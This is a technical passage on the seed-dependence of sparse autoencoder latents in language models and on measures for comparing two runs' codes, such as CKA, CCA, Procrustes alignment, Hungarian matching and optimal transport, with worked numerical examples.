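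Several results support this account. In GPT-2 and three other models, removing only the part of a latent's contribution that is perpendicular to v caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. In two Gemma models, where the leading direction is less dominant, 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 latents recurred. A tilted pair also needs larger activations than a single aligned latent, so an L1 penalty should discourage it. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss in GPT-2 raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent and barely changed the reconstruction error. Tilted latents nevertheless became more common, although most of them now recurred.

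Latents of this kind make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed v from the activations before training, still only 44 to 68 per cent of all latents recurred, depending on the model. It is also unclear how many such latents Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries contain, because those dictionaries were wider, came from a different layer and were trained on 200 times as many distinct tokens.

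### More training and wider dictionaries

Short training produces unmatched latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose to compare SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2.2 per cent of the latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 16.9 per cent after 25 million and 28.9 per cent after 50 million.

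The reconstructions were already close to the reference at these sizes. After only 5 million tokens, matching latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for two thirds of them, although the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.454. Many latents evidently had a recognisable counterpart long before the two decoder directions aligned.

More training does not remove all the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off near 8 per cent, while the share of stable latents kept rising slowly. A lack of data therefore probably doesn't explain the last 8 per cent. Runs stuck in different local minima would produce the same plateau.

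If runs miss features because their dictionaries are too small, wider dictionaries should find more of them. At layer 7 of GPT-2, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents barely changed the stable share, which went from 44.7 to 43.2 per cent, so the number of stable latents rose from about 7,300 to 28,300. The narrower SAEs had apparently missed many features that nearly every wide run could find. But the number of unstable latents also rose, from about 1,300 to 3,300. Width had quite different effects elsewhere. The unstable share fell from 21.9 to 8.8 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6.2 to 46.8 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

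Some latents recur reliably at one dictionary width but have no close counterpart at another. Peng and colleagues found this in SAEs for text embeddings. Nearly all the latents in their narrowest SAE had a match in a second run of the same width, but only 59.2 per cent had one in every wider SAE. Missing features therefore can't be the only problem, because a narrow dictionary would then be a subset of a wider one.

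### The type of SAE changes the unstable share

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of SAE on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each input. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits at once. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

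| Type | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
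| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These differences are consistent with runs learning different axes, because a larger k allows more codes for the same activation, while an L1 penalty favours some of these codes over others. A limited number of latents cannot explain the differences by itself, because every dictionary has the same number.

The L1 SAEs also reconstruct less, so they may leave out the part of the activations that the unstable TopK latents represent. This explanation fits JumpReLU less well, because JumpReLU with 93 active latents reaches the same explained variance as TopK with 80 but has about a third as many unstable latents.

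### Do unstable latents span the same subspace in every run?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the shared-subspace explanation more directly. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents fill. Take their decoder directions as the columns of a matrix and compute its SVD. The singular values σₖ measure how much the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them gives the shares qₖ, and the effective rank is

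exp(−Σₖ qₖ log qₖ).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while the values 3 and 1 give 1.75. The effective rank therefore counts the axes but gives less weight to the axes along which the directions hardly spread.

The activations have 768 dimensions. In equally large sets of latents, the effective rank was about 621 for stable latents and 498 for unstable ones. It was 451 for latents with a match in at most 1 per cent of runs. Purely random directions would probably spread at least as widely as the stable latents, so the lower ranks are some evidence that the unstable latents are not just noise. But the unstable latents still span most of the space.

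The next step was to see whether one run's subspace fits another run's latents. Gerasimov and colleagues took the r leading axes of the unstable latents in run A and projected the unstable latents of run B onto them. If X holds the directions from run B and P is the projection, the score is

||PX||² / ||X||²,

which is 1 if the axes from run A capture run B's directions completely. The axes from one run proved to be an accurate substitute for the other run's own. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run also worked about equally well in another. The unstable latents thus seem to occupy a particular region that is similar in every run, even though the individual directions differ.

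However, large subspaces overlap substantially by chance. A random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would score 0.59 on average. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces of a different group of 455 GPT-2 latents, which were partly aligned with the dominant direction. The average overlap between runs was 0.683, compared with 0.592 for random subspaces. The projection test is therefore most informative when r is small.

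Runs could also share a subspace without having chosen between equally good axes. Training builds each decoder direction partly from the errors left by the rest of the SAE. If these errors lie mostly in the same subspace in every run, even latents that never settle will drift into it.

### A dictionary with known features

To check that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of 8 features. The team then trained TopK SAEs on these data from several seeds.

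The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and the same latents recurred in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly. Even so, the subspaces these latents spanned were much more similar between runs than random subspaces are.

The uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries doesn't apply because, with k = 8, it requires a spark above 16, and the plane limits the dictionary's spark to 3.

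The data still contained some information about the 20 features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points with exactly one active unstable latent and subtracted the contributions of the well-recovered latents. The remainders clustered near the true directions. This method required knowing the number of features in the plane, and the explained variance did not improve when they put the recovered directions into the SAE and retrained the encoder.

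As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment shows that a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable, but not that this explains every unstable latent in a language model. The match with GPT-2 is also incomplete. A reappearance probability of 0.25 is well above their limit of 0.05 for unstable latents, and the unstable latents in GPT-2 fill hundreds of dimensions instead of two.

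### Concepts that need more than one direction

A language model could have subspaces like this because some concepts do not fit on a single axis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts form curved shapes, or manifolds, in activation space. An SAE can cover such a shape with many equally good sets of directions, so they consider disagreement between runs natural.

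Days of the week are a standard example. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle when they work out, for instance, which day is two days after Monday. (*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines whether positions between the days reflect movement around the circle or merely the influence of the surrounding text.)

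In this hypothetical example, the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at about 51 degrees, and so on. Run A covers the plane with three decoder directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B does so with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Activations cannot be negative, so each day is a weighted sum of the one or two directions nearest to it. The table gives the activations that reconstruct every day exactly.

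| Day | A, 0° | A, 120° | A, 240° | B, 60° | B, 180° | B, 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Wednesday | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| Saturday | 0.34 | 0 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| Sunday | 1.07 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.07 |

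Both dictionaries have zero error and never use more than two latents at a time, so the objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 is the same for both. An SAE's simple encoder could only approximate these codes. Someone might label the first latent of run A "around Monday" and the second latent of run B "Thursday and Friday". Neither label fits any latent in the other run, and no decoder cosine between the runs exceeds 0.5. A matching threshold of 0.7 would leave all six latents unmatched, although both sets span the same plane.

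An L1 penalty hardly distinguishes these two dictionaries either, with average activation sums of 1.64 and 1.66. But if seven latents are available, an SAE can give each day its own direction, which lowers the sum to 1. All runs that find this solution agree, which may be one reason L1 SAEs have so few unstable latents.

A continuous quantity such as the time of day has no fixed points for the latents to attach to. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on points from a whole circle. The latents divided the circle into arcs, with each latent active on its own arc. If the points are evenly distributed, rotating all the latents by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so the position of the arcs must come from the initial weights or from chance in the data.

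A circle alone would rarely produce unmatched latents, however. If each run has four evenly spaced directions, every direction in one run is within 45 degrees of a direction in the other, just close enough for a cosine of 0.7. With 24, the nearest is at most 7.5 degrees away. Runs can differ much more in higher dimensions, because the number of directions needed to come within 45 degrees of every point grows rapidly with the dimension. If multidimensional concepts cause most of the instability in GPT-2, they probably have more than two dimensions, or their latents also mix in other features.

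Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B to see how they cover real concepts. Different latents were most active in the regions around different days of the week, and the shape of these regions depended on the type of SAE. Some latents were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

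The SAEs generally used more latents for a concept than the concept had dimensions, and these latents partly overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. An SAE can divide a diluted concept among its latents in many ways, as their explanation of seed dependence requires. But their main experiments compare types of SAE and levels of sparsity, not seeds, so they do not measure how many of the latents that fail to recur belong to diluted concepts.

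## How can the codes of two runs be compared?

In the days-of-the-week example, the dictionaries of both runs span the same plane, but no latent in one has a close match in the other. A measure that compares planes would give these runs a perfect score, while a measure that compares single directions would give them a low score. To choose between these measures, we first have to decide which differences between runs are arbitrary. Those differences should not affect the score, but any others should lower it.

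*From Plato to Aristotle* orders such criteria by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Two runs can therefore pass a weak criterion and fail a stronger one, so studies that use different criteria can reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

### Five measures and what leaves them unchanged

Suppose we encode the same n inputs with both runs. The codes from run A form the rows of a matrix X, and the codes from run B form the rows of Y. We subtract the mean of each column so that a constant shift of the code doesn't affect the comparison.

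The simplest measure correlates each coordinate of run A with the same-numbered coordinate of run B. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change the result, and neither does flipping its sign if we take absolute values, but reordering the coordinates does. One-to-one matching removes this dependence on order by first pairing the coordinates so that the total correlation is as high as possible.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one code to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows any invertible linear map. It finds the weighted sum of run A's coordinates and the weighted sum of run B's coordinates that correlate best, then the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

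Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, doesn't align the codes at all. For each run, it takes the dot product between the codes of every two inputs. It then measures how similar the two resulting tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, are. In its linear form,

CKA = ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY||),

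where ||·|| is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If Q is a rotation or reflection, then (YQ)(YQ)ᵀ = YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ, so CKA stays the same. It also stays the same if we multiply a whole code by a constant, but not if we stretch it in one direction only.

The table shows how the measures differ for four images with the codes (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the first coordinate is size and the second is slant. It compares this code with four altered versions. The two correlation columns are averages over both coordinates. The Procrustes score is 1 if the codes can be made identical by a rotation or reflection and by rescaling both coordinates by the same factor.

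| Change to the code | Same-position correlation | Correlation after matching | Procrustes | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the coordinates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate by 45° | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide size by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Add size to slant | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |

All four altered codes contain the same information as the original. In the last row, CKA barely drops and remains high, even though the second coordinate has changed a lot and now follows size much more closely than slant (the correlations are 0.95 and 0.32). Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, and size has nine times the variance of slant in these images.

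### Undoing a rotation

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ||X − YQ||². Expanding the square gives

||X||² + ||Y||² − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one with the largest trace.

The SVD gives the answer. Write YᵀX = USVᵀ, where S is diagonal with entries s₁, s₂ and so on. The trace then equals Σᵢ sᵢwᵢᵢ, where wᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of W = VᵀQᵀU. Since W is itself a rotation or reflection, none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when W is the identity, which means that

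Q = UVᵀ.

In the example, the 45-degree rotation turns the four codes into (2.83, −1.41), (1.41, −2.83), (−1.41, 2.83) and (−2.83, 1.41). The matrix YᵀX has the rows (25.5, 2.83) and (−25.5, 2.83). Its singular values are 36 and 4, V is the identity, and U has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). So Q equals U, and the first image's code becomes

(2.83 · 0.71 + 1.41 · 0.71, 2.83 · 0.71 − 1.41 · 0.71) = (3, 1).

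The other three codes return to their original values as well.

A single image would not have been enough. With only (3, 1) and (2.83, −1.41), the second singular value is zero, so we could flip the sign of the second column of U without changing the trace. This gives a reflection that also sends (2.83, −1.41) to (3, 1), but it sends the second image to (1.8, 2.6) instead of (3, −1). In general, the codes used for the fit must vary in every direction, so we need at least as many images as coordinates.

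### A perfect score with no matching coordinates

Procrustes, CKA and CCA scores do not change when one of the two codes is rotated. For example, if we compare a code that has 64 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance with a randomly rotated copy of itself, all three scores are 1, but the correlation between a coordinate of the original and one of the copy is typically only about 0.125. A high score is therefore no evidence that "coordinate 3 means slant" holds in both runs.

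A high score shows that the runs contain similar information in a similar arrangement. A coordinate-by-coordinate measure would understate this similarity. After Procrustes alignment, we can also compare coordinates one by one, but any agreement then describes the rotated code. The labels belong to run A's axes, which we imposed on run B through the alignment.

### Should stretching count as a difference?

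CCA ignores stretching, but CKA and Procrustes don't. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) argues for ignoring it because a network typically applies an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) to a layer's output before using it. The next layer can therefore undo any invertible linear map, as the linear decoder did with G.

Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections to measures that ignore stretching. First, training depends on scale, since gradient descent learns directions with large variance before others. Second, the directions with the largest variance are similar across networks trained from different initial weights, but these measures give the same score to networks that agree only on those directions as to networks that agree only on the directions with the smallest variance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment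 Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's units. It is an invertible linear map, but it changes how a network behaves, so it isn't clear that a similarity measure should ignore it.

CCA is uninformative when the code has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. If X and Y are invertible square matrices, then A = X⁻¹Y turns X into Y exactly, however unrelated the two runs are. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps must then give every such code the same score. To compare SAEs with 32,768 latents, CCA would need well over 32,768 inputs.

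To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different initial weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time. CCA did so 1.4 per cent of the time using the mean canonical correlation and 10.6 per cent using the mean squared canonical correlation. Earlier studies, using CCA or searching for matching groups of units, had suggested that the intermediate layers of such networks have little in common, so the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. On transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well. The test compares whole layers, so CKA's success on it isn't evidence about single units.

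Invertible maps, including nonlinear ones, leave mutual information unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues consider it useless for comparing representations. In a fully invertible network, for example, the mutual information between any two layers is the same.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

SAE researchers label individual latents, so a measure that ignores rotations would miss the differences they care about. But the order of the latents is arbitrary, so researchers usually match latents between the two runs by the cosines between their decoder directions.

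Suppose that two SAEs have three latents each, with these decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B. Suppose A1 and A2 both match B1, with cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.90, and A3 matches B3 with a similarity of 0.40. At a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents in run A count as shared.

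The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.95. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would raise A2's cosine from 0.60 to 0.90 but leave A1 with only 0.10. Only A1 and B1 pass the threshold, so one of the three features counts as shared.

In nearest-neighbour matching, we check whether run B has any latent that points in about the same direction as a given latent in run A. The result depends on which run we start from. If we start from run B, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, so only one of its three latents has a match. Hungarian matching gives the same result in both directions, but it takes longer to compute because its running time grows with roughly the cube of the number of latents.

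In practice, the two rules nearly always give the same result. Gerasimov and colleagues found an overlap of 0.978 between the two sets of matched latents (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one). In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the exceptions were latents like A2, whose nearest neighbour already had a partner.

Other details of the rule matter much more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST from three seeds. When they required only a decoder cosine above 0.7 with the nearest neighbour, 48.28 per cent of the latents had a match. When they applied Paulo and Belrose's rule to the same SAEs, which also requires the encoder rows to agree, only 1.74 per cent did. So most latents that had a counterpart pointing in a similar direction had none that also detected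 the feature in a similar way.

Jedryszek and Crook also took the absolute value of each cosine, so latents pointing in opposite directions could count as a match. That makes sense for a dense coordinate, whose sign is arbitrary. But in most SAEs activations are never negative, so latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction in opposite ways and are not interchangeable.

### Directions, activations and effects

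Decoder cosines compare what two latents add to the reconstruction when they are active. They don't show when the latents are active, or what the rest of the network does with the result. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a separate similarity for each of these. For latents j and k with directions dⱼ and dₖ and activations hⱼ and hₖ, the activation similarity is

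ρ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]),

where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. For causal similarity, they remove each latent's contribution in turn, record how the network's output changes on every input, and take the cosine between the two sets of changes.

Direction and activation similarity can be independent, even in SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small constructions. In the first, the activations always point in one direction but vary in strength. One latent is active when the strength is at most 2, and the other when it is greater. Their directions are identical, so the decoder cosine is 1, but they are never active together, so the activation similarity is 0. In the second, every activation is a multiple of g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular.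 One latent adds the g₁ part and the other the g₂ part. The latents are always active together with equal strength, so the activation similarity is 1, but their directions are perpendicular, so the decoder cosine is 0.

If the rest of the network is linear, with matrix J, the three kinds of similarity are related by

causal similarity = ρ · cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ).

Latents that are rarely active together therefore can't have similar effects across inputs, whatever their directions. The second factor can also differ greatly from the decoder cosine, because J changes angles. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine of 0.98. But if u has no effect on the output, removing one latent changes the output in the opposite direction to removing the other. Conversely, perpendicular directions can have identical effects. The formula is only an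 approximation because real networks are not linear, and it works best when removing a latent changes the activations only slightly.

A related formula combines direction, activation and strength. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares the vectors that two matched latents add to the activations of a vision model. The squared difference between these vectors, summed over many image patches and divided by the squared size of the first latent's contribution, equals

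1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. If the second latent were never active, the error would be 1. With r = 1 and both cosines at 0.95, it is 0.20. With the same decoder cosine but an activation similarity of 0.70, it rises to 0.67, so two latents that look like an excellent match by direction can still make quite different contributions. Strength matters too. If both cosines are 1 but the second latent is only half as active, the error is 0.25. (Li uses this formula to predict whether removing either latent has the same effect on the model's output.)

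Decoder cosines only make sense if both SAEs reconstruct activations from the same layer of the same network. Two language models trained from different seeds may both have 768-dimensional activations, but the axes of their activation spaces have no fixed relation, so a cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other would be as arbitrary as a comparison of coordinate 3 in two dense codes. In a dense autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, a coordinate doesn't have one fixed direction to compare, because its effect on the image depends on the rest of the code. Activation similarity needs only the same inputs, and causal similarity also needs comparable outputs, such as predictions over the same vocabulary.

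### When one latent corresponds to several

One-to-one matching can't produce a good match when run A has a single latent for food and run B has separate ones for fruit, vegetables and meat. Suvorikova and colleagues handle such cases with optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution of weight into another with the least total movement.

Each latent gets a weight equal to its mean squared activation, which they call its energy, as a share of the total for its SAE. Let aⱼ be the weights in run A and bₖ those in run B. A transport plan is a table of nonnegative numbers Pⱼₖ whose rows sum to aⱼ and whose columns sum to bₖ. Moving weight from latent j to latent k costs 2(1 − ρ) per unit, so it costs nothing if their activations are proportional. The best plan minimises the total cost

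Σⱼₖ Pⱼₖ · 2(1 − ρⱼₖ),

plus a small term that spreads the weight out and makes the plan easier to compute. The fraction Pⱼₖ/aⱼ then shows how much of latent j corresponds to latent k.

Suppose that the fruit, vegetable and meat latents have the same direction as the food latent, are never active together, and account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its energy. Their activation similarities with the food latent are the square roots of these shares, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. Hungarian matching would pair the food latent with only one of the three. The transport plan divides the food latent's weight among them in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

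The plan can also represent absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, run B's food latent might stay inactive on texts about potatoes because the potato latent also adds the food direction there. The plan then assigns the corresponding share of run A's food latent to run B's potato latent. In both examples, Suvorikova and colleagues' proofs cover only the latents involved. In a full dictionary, other latents can also receive some of the same weight, so the fractions are harder to interpret.

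They found a lopsided match of this sort in SAEs with 64 latents, trained from different seeds on a very small language model, TinyStories-1M. A latent in one SAE and a latent in another both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan assigned 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore matches most of what the first does, but also does much else.

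Comparisons based on activations depend on the inputs. For five of these SAEs, the mean cost between two seeds was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families, on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference was small, but it appeared in all ten pairs of seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two topics in three larger models.

A plain count of matched latents will usually show more disagreement between runs than an energy-weighted score, because it gives weak latents the same weight as strong ones. In the larger models, the least active latents together had a tenth of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement between seeds. The most active latents, which together had half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 per cent.

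The smoothing term spreads weight over many latents, so the measured difference isn't zero even when an SAE is compared with itself. At the strongest smoothing setting that Suvorikova and colleagues tried, correcting for this removed about three quarters of the measured difference between topics.

### Testing the measure on known cases

We can check a measure on altered copies of a single SAE, where we know the right answer. Li made one kind of copy by reordering the latents and rescaling their weights without changing any contribution, and another by keeping the decoder directions but giving each latent another latent's encoder row. A good measure should rate the first kind as identical to the original and the second as different. Li's test, which compares the effects of removing matched latents, accepted all 640 pairs from the first kind and none of the 640 from the second. Decoder cosines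 fail this check because every pair from the second kind has a cosine of 1.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

To interpret a similarity score, we need to know what score unrelated codes would get. For cosines between decoder directions, the natural baseline is a random dictionary. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the probability that a random direction has at least a given cosine with a target falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent's decoder direction.

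Random directions are a weak control, however, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this alone might make two dictionaries similar. Li therefore trained two kinds of control dictionaries. The first kind had random decoder directions that stayed frozen while the encoders and biases learned. The second learned from Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations, so its matches could reflect only that covariance. In three settings with different models, layers and widths, between 12 and 70 per cent of the real matches passed Li's test. None of the 3,200 pairs from the frozen dictionaries in each setting passed. Li trained Gaussian dictionaries in two of the settings, and only 1 of their 5,120 pairs passed.

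Another baseline shuffles the matches, leaving both dictionaries unchanged but giving each latent the partner of a different latent. If shuffled pairs scored nearly as well as real ones, the scores would reflect something that all latents have in common. None of Li's 4,608 shuffled pairs passed.

For dense codes, we can shuffle the inputs instead, so that row 1 of X belongs to a different image from row 1 of Y. This control matters most when there are few inputs. For two unrelated random codes with p coordinates and n inputs, CKA is approximately

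p / (n + p + 1).

With 768 coordinates, that gives about 0.88 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. A CKA of 0.88 could therefore be strong evidence of similarity or none, depending on the number of inputs.

The baseline has to follow the same procedure as the real comparison. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score, which raises the score expected by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that correcting for this can change a conclusion. The correction moved the trend of CKA with model size, measured between vision models and the LLaMA-1 language models, from 0.68 to −0.85. When the paper compared language models at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its sign.

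### Seeds, thresholds and new data

Two SAEs that start from the same weights can match for that reason alone. If each run moves a direction to a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, and the two runs move it in unrelated ways, the two trained directions will still have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think an earlier study's success in matching features between adjacent layers probably depended on this shared seed.

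A comparison needs more than two seeds, because a single pair of runs may be unusual. In Suvorikova and colleagues' comparison of story topics, the standard error due to the choice of documents was 0.0018, and the standard error due to the choice of five training seeds was 0.0038. An error bar based on documents alone would have missed the larger source of uncertainty. The ten pairs that can be formed from five SAEs aren't independent measurements, because each SAE appears in four of them.

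The result can also depend on the threshold. In the cosine table above, nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching both find two shared features at a threshold of 0.5 and one at 0.92. They disagree at 0.7 because A2's cosine is 0.90 under nearest-neighbour matching and 0.60 under Hungarian matching. Plotting the result for a range of thresholds shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of threshold. When Li tried a stricter and a looser limit in his test, the share of matches that passed changed, but the order of his three settings didn't.

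Any alignment or matching fitted to data also needs to be tested on inputs not used in the fit. If the codes have as many coordinates as there are inputs, a linear map can align two unrelated codes perfectly on those inputs but fail on new ones. Li used 4,000 images to train his SAEs, 500 to make predictions about the matches and another 500 to score them. He then repeated the scoring on 500 new images.

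Picking out the most striking latents creates the same problem. Li found eight pairs for which his prediction was wrong in the same way on both scoring sets, but on a third set of images it was still wrong for only one of them. Suvorikova and colleagues guarded against this by using one half of their documents to select the latents that contributed most to a difference and the other half to measure those contributions. Because the words in a document are not independent, they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole documents instead of single words. Even so, when a few rare documents had a large effect on the result, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time.

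## What can be concluded from interpreting a single run?

Most people who interpret an autoencoder have only one run, so they can't match its coordinates to another run's. They can still ask whether a conclusion would hold if another run had learned the same information on different axes. The table shows the answers for some claims about a digit autoencoder, using a hypothetical second run whose decoder compensates for the change of axes, so that both runs produce the same images.

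| Claim about run A | Still true after a rotation? | After any invertible linear map? | After any smooth invertible map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 3 measures slant | No | No | No |
| Two particular digits are nearest neighbours in the code | Yes | No | No |
| Some weighted sum of the coordinates gives the slant | Yes | Yes | No |
| The midpoint between two digits' codes decodes to a certain image | Yes | Yes | No |
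| The code distinguishes left-leaning from right-leaning digits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A path from one digit to another has a certain length in the decoded images | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the claim can fail, not that it always does. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs affects only the first claim.

### Reading the whole code or one coordinate

A linear probe is a simple predictor that multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. With weights a and a constant b, its output is a·z + b. Say that it predicts slant in run A, and that the code of run B is z′ = Qz, where Q is a rotation. A rotation doesn't change dot products, so

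a·z + b = (Qa)·(Qz) + b = (Qa)·z′ + b.

A probe on run B with weights Qa therefore makes the same prediction for every image. If the codes are related by some other invertible matrix G instead of Q, the weights (G⁻¹)ᵀa do the same. So if a linear probe can read slant from one code, another can read it equally well from the other.

The equality also covers probes trained with an L2 penalty on their weights, because a and Qa have the same length. It doesn't cover probes trained with an L1 penalty, which favours weights concentrated in a few coordinates and so depends on the axes.

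In general, we cannot rewrite a probe that reads a single coordinate zᵢ as one that reads a single new coordinate z′ⱼ. The new coordinate equals q·z, where q is row j of Q. Unless q points along axis i, some vector v is perpendicular to q but has a nonzero i-th entry. Moving the code along v changes zᵢ but not z′ⱼ, so the two probes cannot agree everywhere, provided that the codes fill the space around z.

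Four images have size and slant (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). In run A, the rule "z₂ > 0" selects the two with positive slant. After the 45-degree rotation, the rule "z′₁ + z′₂ > 0" selects the same two. But the values of z′₁ are 2.83 and −1.41 for the images with positive slant, and 1.41 and −2.83 for the others. No threshold on z′₁ or z′₂ alone classifies more than three of the four correctly.

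*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* reports a similar split between the whole code and single latents in SAEs. Pythia-160M was trained over five generations, each on text generated by the previous one, and an SAE was adapted to each generation by further training. A control model was trained on real text. Probes that used all the SAE's latents did about as well as in the control, but probes restricted to the best one, two or five latents did worse, so the information was still in the code but less concentrated. Results for the larger model Gemma-2-2B were mixed and depended on the layer. The paper compares generations, not seeds, and the SAEs are not exact rotations of each other, but it shows that evidence about the whole code doesn't carry over to single latents.

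### Distances between codes, and distances through the decoder

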